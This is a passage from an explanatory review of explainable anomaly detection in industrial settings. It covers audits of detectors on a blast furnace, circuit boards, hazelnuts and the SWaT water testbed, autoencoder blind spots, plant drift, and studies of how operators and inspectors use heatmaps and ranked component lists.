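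For district heating substations, Roelofs and colleagues report the three measurements with the largest average corrections as candidate root causes. A list of three suits a technician who can check several parts in one visit, but it is also more likely than a single candidate to include the right measurement by chance. With 20 measurements, a random list of three would include it 15% of the time. According to the project's software page, *energy fault detector*, the substation data include fault labels and maintenance information, so other researchers could compare each list with the repair that followed. The page also lists SHAP as a planned addition, which would let them compare two attribution methods on the same alarms.

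*Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses 18 months of records. The researchers tested an autoencoder on each of the last four datasets in turn, covering eight months, and it detected two anomalies. Adding the first ten months to the training data made it detect one of them slightly earlier. The explanations consistently identified the same component as most affected, but this consistency doesn't show that they were correct. The test also differs from live use because, in ordinary cross-validation, a model tested on one period is also trained on later ones.

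### A blast furnace

Mishra and colleagues worked with Paul Wurth, a Luxembourg company that employs one of them, to apply conditional attribution to a working blast furnace. This method replaces a sensor's values with those from similar normal moments. The records contain 2 million observations of temperature, pressure and gas composition from more than 100 sensors. The team trained an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder on normal operation. Experts helped choose the length of the input window to match the time material takes to move through the furnace and react.

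Process engineers examined the resulting heatmaps for past anomalies and judged that they identified the correct sensor groups in nearly every case. Mishra and colleagues do not report how many anomalies or engineers there were, or whether the engineers already knew the cause when they saw the heatmap. They also give no results for other methods on the furnace, so raw errors might have satisfied the engineers just as well. Outsiders can't check because the data are confidential.

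The team also inserted six types of artificial fault into the records of single sensors and of correlated groups. The faults were spikes, constant offsets, added noise, gradual drift, clipping at a limit and a drop to zero. The team states that the method consistently found the altered sensors, but gives no success rate.

These artificial faults are easier to trace than real ones because they change only the recorded numbers. The other sensors' readings are still those of a healthy furnace, so the method can find normal moments that match them well. In a real disturbance, many of those readings would be abnormal too. On SWaT, where the plant did react to the attacks, the method often missed every attacked component.

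Mishra and colleagues present early diagnosis as the main benefit. The furnace's chemical cycles last several hours, and a fault that goes unnoticed for too long causes irreversible loss of material. They did not measure on the furnace how early the explanations became correct, but they did on SWaT, with the score

timing = 2EA / (E + A)

E is 1 minus the fraction of the attack that passes before an attacked component first enters the top three. A is the fraction of the attack during which at least one attacked component is in the top three. Conditional attribution averaged 0.50, and ShaTS, the grouped version of Shapley values, averaged 0.42.

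The first attack shows why a method can look better on stored records than in live use. The method's overall ranking placed the manipulated valve in the top three, which counts as a full success, but its timing score was only 0.10. Since A can never exceed E, the valve was in the top three for at most about a tenth of the attack. An operator watching at the time would mostly have seen other components ranked there.

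### An inspection model that relied on fine image detail

An audit uses explanations to look for flaws in the detector rather than in the plant. One such flaw is the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that the effect is widespread in anomaly detectors and comes more from the structure of the models than from the data. They suggested combining several kinds of detector so that their weaknesses cancel out.

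The later audit of defect detectors by Kauffmann and colleagues, whose journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), traces one such flaw in detail. The detector, D2Neighbors, compares a photograph x with normal training photographs u_j:

score(x) = soft minimum over j of ‖x − u_j‖²

The score is roughly the squared distance to the closest normal photographs. To explain it, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the model. LRP first divides the score among the training photographs, giving the closest ones the largest shares. It then divides each photograph's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from that photograph. The result is a contribution plot that uses normal photographs in place of a reconstruction.

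These maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from irrelevant background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a mathematical step that rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and then converts it back. The two conversions cancel, so the score doesn't change, but LRP can now attribute it to patterns as well as pixels:

contribution of pattern k ∝ (v_k · (x − u_j))²

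where v_k is the pattern. The background contributions came mostly from the finest patterns.

The researchers tested this diagnosis by resizing the photographs more smoothly to remove the fine detail, and the detectors got worse. They then tried to repair the detectors by blurring every input.

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
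| D2Neighbors with absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors with fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| D2Neighbors with blurring | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore with blurring | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The variants of D2Neighbors support the diagnosis. The version using absolute differences, which gives many small background differences more influence, lost the most performance, while the version using fourth powers, which gives them less, lost the least. These results and the successful repair make the audit much stronger evidence than a convincing heatmap would be.

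The audit only simulated the change in conditions, and its figures are averages over the five of 15 product categories in which D2Neighbors had an F1 above 0.9. Smoother images lowered the anomaly scores, so resetting the threshold might have recovered part of the loss without any blurring. Blurring could also hide hairline scratches on other products. The explanation indicated which of many possible changes to test, although an engineer who happened to try another resizing program would have found the problem without it.

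### Alarms raised for the wrong reason

In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) audited an autoencoder that inspects photographs of hazelnuts and screws. Its anomaly score is the largest single-pixel difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. The autoencoder classified 99 of 110 hazelnuts (90%) and 128 of 160 screws (80%) correctly, using a threshold chosen on those same images.

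The researchers compared LIME and SHAP explanations with outlines of the true defects. For one hazelnut with a cut in its shell, both methods highlighted the top of the nut instead. For all four screws they show, the detector correctly reported a defect, but the highest attributions were outside it. They conclude that the detector was sometimes right for the wrong reason. They identified these cases by eye and did not count them, so the audit gives no error rate.

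The explanations may also misrepresent the alarms. For LIME, Rashid and colleagues divided each photograph into about 100 segments and made 5,000 copies in which random segments came from the reconstruction. They then measured the mean squared difference between each copy and the original, without passing the copies back through the network. A copy differs from the original only in the replaced segments, so this difference is the sum of those segments' squared errors divided by the number of pixels. LIME can therefore only recover each segment's total error, which anyone could read directly from the error map.

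That total also differs from the detector's score. Suppose a small hole covers 20 pixels, each with an error of 100, and a blurred edge covers 300 pixels, each with an error of 30. The anomaly score is the largest error, 100, which comes entirely from the hole. The squared errors add up to 200,000 for the hole and 270,000 for the edge, so LIME ranks the edge first, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the alarm was false. Finding the pixel with the largest error would show that the hole caused the alarm.

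The suspected flaw is still plausible because autoencoders of this type often produce blurred images, with large errors at the borders of objects. *Online unsupervised industrial anomaly detection with adaptive resonance patch prototype memory* warns that losing fine detail can cause false alarms on normal regions.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with attention weights that show which components influence each prediction. In an audit of the SWaT testbed, the version trained on summaries of network traffic detected nine attacks, but its alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers. The researchers concluded that it had detected the attacks by chance, which would not have been clear from the number of detections alone.

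The version trained on sensor readings raised alarms for 20 attacks. In 15 of them, its explanations named a component that the attackers had targeted, and in 12 they showed correct or partly correct links between components. The researchers, who say they are not experts in the water system, judged the links themselves and sometimes gave partial credit for a link that pointed in the wrong direction.

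### Anomalies that raise no alarm

Explaining alarms can't reveal the faults a detector misses. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that these can include readings far from anything in the training data. The proof is short for PCA. The model reconstructs x as PPᵀx, and the columns of P are perpendicular and have length 1, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. For any reading of the form a = Pc,

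PPᵀa = PPᵀPc = Pc = a

The reconstruction is perfect no matter how large c is. For example, the three-sensor detector gives (1000, 1000, 1000) a score of zero, even if the plant has never run above 20. The gradient there is also zero, so a saliency map would be blank.

Autoencoders with ReLU units can have the same problem. Once an input is beyond the edge of the training data, moving it further in the same direction may switch no more units on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear model. Bouman and Heskes found such regions in small artificial datasets, as well as regions of low error between two clusters of normal data. If a plant runs at either 10 or 20, its detector might accept 15. A simple limit on each sensor would catch a reading of 1000 but miss 15.

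An autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s reconstructed an artificial image with an error of 0.014, although the image resembled none of these digits. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

None of these experiments used plant data, and the researchers deliberately searched for failures. Real faults might never fall in such regions. The regions varied with the random starting weights and the choice of digits. They could also disappear after one round of training and return after the next, so a check on one trained model may not hold after retraining.

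For larger models, Bouman and Heskes suggest searching for such anomalies with projected gradient descent, the algorithm that ABIGX uses to repair a faulty reading. One way to set up the search is

maximise the distance from normal data, subject to SPE(x) ≤ control limit

An engineer would then have to decide whether the plant could ever produce the readings it finds.

### From the benchmark to a changing plant

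An audit on benchmark data covers only the faults and conditions in that benchmark. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most recent inspection datasets contain four or five types of defect, while a real production line might have more than 20. In three of the nine datasets it lists, the defects were made in a laboratory.

Plants also change after training, as Koistinen and colleagues found when they tested detectors on SWaT recordings from several years. They set the alarm threshold on how much the anomaly score s rises from one moment to the next:

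c_t = max(0, s_t − s_{t−1})

The target false-alarm rate was 0.001, or about one false alarm every three hours with a reading every ten seconds. When the model trained on 2015 data was applied to normal operation in 2017, the rate rose to around 0.01, or three to four false alarms an hour. The paper cites a view that even one false alarm every six months can be too many in industry.

Resetting the threshold with normal data from 2017 kept false alarms low on the 2019 recordings, but the model no longer detected attacks effectively. Retraining it on 2017 data had the same result. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed, which a new threshold can't correct. The 2019 recordings contain only a few attacks, so the loss of detection is hard to measure precisely.

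The usual benchmark score reveals little about such problems. One long attack makes up more than 40% of the attack data from 2015, so an ordinary autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.72 while detecting only five attacks. Koistinen and colleagues' sensor model detected 15 attacks, with an F1 of 0.77, when the threshold was chosen to maximise F1. With the threshold on rises, it detected 20 attacks but had an F1 of only 0.03, because the model then rarely repeats an alarm during the same attack. That threshold could also miss a fault that develops slowly.

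Explanations of the false alarms in 2017 did help to identify the drift. They repeatedly pointed to the water-quality sensor AIT201 and a few other sensors, which led the researchers to suspect lasting changes in those signals. The researchers did not examine the signals in detail, so the cause could be a recalibrated sensor, a worn one or a real change in the water. A technician could narrow down the cause by comparing the sensor's reading with a test of a water sample.

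## Studies with operators and inspectors

An explanation that accurately reflects how the model works can still be useless to the person who receives the alarm. Some researchers have measured how well people perform tasks with explanations, while others have asked people for their opinions of the explanations. The industrial experiments that measured performance used product images, not sensor readings from a plant.

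### Inspecting circuit boards with heatmaps

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, randomly divided experienced workers into two groups. Each worker judged the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each photograph. Of the 200, 28 showed a defect. Both groups saw a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap marking suspicious areas.

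In the final sample, 22 workers saw only the score and 26 also saw the heatmap. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It was 7.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of the defects, against 82% without, and were just as fast. The analysis excluded five workers without heatmaps and one with them because they ran out of time, but including all the excluded workers raises the difference slightly, to 8.1 points.

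The team repeated the task with people recruited online, some of whom had no AI support, and ran a similar experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays.

| Participants | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap | Algorithm alone | Wrong predictions overruled, score only | Wrong predictions overruled, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers | – | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
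| 430 online participants | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 95.6% | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| 113 radiologists | – | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The first four numeric columns give balanced accuracy. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the algorithm alone because they often overruled it when it was right. With heatmaps, workers did slightly better than the algorithm.

The factory study provides less evidence about cases where the algorithm is wrong, because the algorithm made only five mistakes on the 200 boards, three of them false alarms. Workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110 wrong predictions, and workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130, but all of these judgements concern the same five photographs. Radiologists with heatmaps, by contrast, overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without. They also followed correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%), so the heatmaps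 may have made them more willing to agree in general. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the radiologists' difference on wrong predictions, so it may be due to chance.

According to the supplement to the study's preprint (2024), the factory algorithm measures how closely a photograph resembles images of faultless boards, and the heatmap shows where it differs from them. The factory heatmap is therefore related to the contribution plot and is not a gradient map. The radiologists' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. Senoner and colleagues write that the heatmap carries no more information than the score "from an AI perspective", but it gives the worker a location, which the score can't. The gain could therefore come from understanding the score or from knowing where to look.

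### Highlights in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested what happens when the marked location is wrong. Participants read a message saying whether an AI had found a fault, then had five seconds to check an image of 81 chocolate bars. In one block of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers, not a real AI, wrote the messages and placed the boxes so that they could control every kind of mistake. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants. The table gives the error rates from the second, which used only faults that were hard to see.

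| Situation | Message only | Message and box |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Real fault, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Real fault that the AI missed, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault and no alarm | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Boxes halved the overall error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were in the right place. But when the AI correctly reported a fault and the box was misplaced, people missed the fault more than half the time. Eye tracking showed that they searched the rest of the image for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Many seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the alarm was false. The first experiment, with easier faults, had the same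 pattern with smaller differences.

On a true alarm, a correct box removed 30.8 points of error and a misplaced one added 24.8, so roughly speaking, boxes help on balance if more than about 45% of them are in the right place. In the control-system experiments, the best detector's raw errors fell below that level, ranking the manipulated component first for 39% of the manipulations it caught. The comparison is loose, because 82% of the boxes on true alarms were correct in the experiment with boxes, people would probably learn to ignore worse ones, and an operator can work down a ranked list. Still, the estimate suggests that explanations can be right fairly often and do more harm than good.

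The participants came from a university pool, and two thirds of the images contained a fault, a far higher share than on most production lines.

### When explanations make wrong alarms more convincing

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output. Müller and colleagues did not find it for false alarms, where the boxes made people a second faster and no less accurate. They attribute this to how easy an intact chocolate bar is to recognise. Earlier studies with more ambiguous images often found false alarms particularly harmful. Plant alarms are probably closer to those ambiguous images, since the readings an explanation highlights may look odd even when nothing is broken.

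*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured the problem more directly. It showed 32 people product images with a model's prediction and an explanation, and asked whether the prediction was right and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counted as misleading if the person found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict. The shares of misleading explanations for three methods were 3.1%, 11.7% and 18.4%. People rated one of the other methods slightly more helpful than the one with the lowest share. The measure doesn't show whether people would have made the same mistakes without any explanation.

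*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. It proposes that before users can accept a recommendation, they should have to answer a question such as why it might be wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested another approach with models that answer questions about images. Showing a quality score next to each explanation made users more accurate, even compared with a group that saw random scores. These results come from outside industry, and the medical evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of many medical studies, found both positive and negative effects of explainability.

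Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, because gains on correct alarms may outweigh losses on wrong ones. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns alarms about attacks on drones, measures these gains and losses separately. It records each operator's decision before and after the explanation appears, then measures how often operators drop a wrong judgement when the AI is right and how often they keep a correct one when the AI is wrong. The same design would suit plant alarms.

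### What practitioners prefer

People's ratings don't always reflect a real difference in performance. When Senoner and colleagues asked the factory workers whether the system would be useful in their job, the average answer on a seven-point scale was 5.27 without heatmaps and 5.23 with them. Each worker had seen only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Ratings can also rise without evidence that people work better. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including a Siemens heatmap, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised the average rating for understanding the model from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was correct, so the extra trust may have been misplaced. The text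 for the heatmap also mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy to 96.3%, which could increase a reader's trust even if they understood nothing else in the text.

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with control systems, mostly in security roles. Participants saw a ranked list of components for an attack on the SWaT water plant and rated how useful it would be from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the length of the list and the chance that it left out the manipulated component.

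| Components listed | Lowest chance of omission | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.86 (20%) | 2.00 (40%) | 1.29 (70%) |
| 5 | 4.14 (10%) | 2.57 (30%) | 1.57 (50%) |
| 10 | 4.29 (5%) | 2.86 (20%) | 1.57 (40%) |
| 20 | 4.43 (5%) | 3.14 (10%) | 2.14 (30%) |

A list of all 34 components scored only 2.43, even though it can't omit anything. According to Fung and colleagues, the middle column roughly matches the accuracy of their ensemble on SWaT, and the last column roughly matches the accuracy of raw errors. Practitioners would therefore find the ensemble slightly to moderately useful and raw errors hardly useful.

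Fung and colleagues conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 components. The table gives only weak support for this, because the longer lists mostly came with lower chances of omission. When the chance of omission was 10% for both, lists of five components scored 4.14 and lists of twenty scored 3.14. Participants may have judged each percentage against the others offered for the same length. With seven participants, one person changing an answer by one point also moves an average by 0.14. There is stronger evidence that participants cared a great deal about omissions. Some complained that false alarms already sent them on "wild goose chases", and two said that operators would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate.

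### Ratings from a power station

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard they built for a 900-megawatt unit of the LEAG power station in Boxberg, Germany, using an autoencoder and ten years of records. In September 2023, they presented it to operators at a training centre and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each element of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

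Participants gave the highest ratings to a ring chart of how much each signal contributed to the alarm, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look. They rated a plot of the actual signal against its expected course almost as highly. Most called the plot absolutely helpful, whereas finding a signal's normal limits in the existing control system takes many manual steps. They considered similar past cases helpful mainly when someone had already found the cause and written it in the log. They also valued the dashboard's list of related alarms because it saved them from searching for those alarms themselves. This surprised the researchers, since the control system already displays every alarm.

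Dix and colleagues added a short text summary after the interviews because interviewees had suggested it, so the operators never rated text explanations. Interviewees also asked for the coded sensor names to be translated, because a new field operator may not be able to read them.

The operators' two favourite elements both have known weaknesses. The ring chart adds up raw reconstruction errors, so it is prone to smearing, where a faulty sensor raises the errors of healthy ones. The expected course, which Dix and colleagues present as a kind of counterfactual, is the autoencoder's reconstruction, so one faulty sensor can also distort the expected values of healthy ones. The operators had no way to notice such errors in a short demonstration. They gave their ratings to the people who had built the dashboard, and nobody measured whether the dashboard helped them diagnose a fault.

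### Useful explanations that aren't faithful

A preference is poor evidence of faithfulness because the person giving it usually can't see what the model computes. The students who put more trust in maps from robust networks couldn't see this either.

Better performance by workers doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. The correct boxes in the chocolate experiment helped people greatly, although there was no model behind them. The Siemens heatmaps may well be faithful, but the workers' performance doesn't establish it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that most papers on industrial inspection show a heatmap on "the right region" without testing whether those pixels drive the prediction.

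A faithful explanation can also lead people to worse decisions. A detector may correctly reject a defective part while reacting to irrelevant detail in the background, as the inspection model that Kauffmann and colleagues audited partly did. If a faithful heatmap then marks the background, the inspector may see nothing wrong there and approve the part, just as people did when the box was on an intact bar. In a control room, a faithful explanation of a late alarm may consist mostly of side effects, and a complete list of attributions may be too long to use.

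### Usefulness as the standard in a control room

The best reply is that operators are responsible for the plant, not the model. Dix and colleagues take this view and say their dashboard is meant to give insight into the state of the process rather than the model's reasoning. An operator who gets a suggestion can have someone inspect the pump, and if such suggestions are right often enough, they save time whether or not they reflect the model's reasoning. A plant could then judge explanations by how quickly and correctly operators use them to diagnose recorded faults, perhaps in a training simulator like LEAG's.

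This is convincing when operators use the explanation only to decide where to look first. It is less convincing when they use it to judge whether the anomaly is real, which is the purpose of the explanations in the LEAG dashboard. An operator who cancels an alarm after finding nothing wrong with the highlighted component is assuming that the alarm depended on that component. If the explanation is unfaithful, that assumption is false, and the real fault may be somewhere nobody has checked. The people who missed faults in the chocolate experiment seem to have made this mistake. A plant can reduce the risk by not letting operators cancel an alarm based on the explanation alone, but then the explanation saves them less time.
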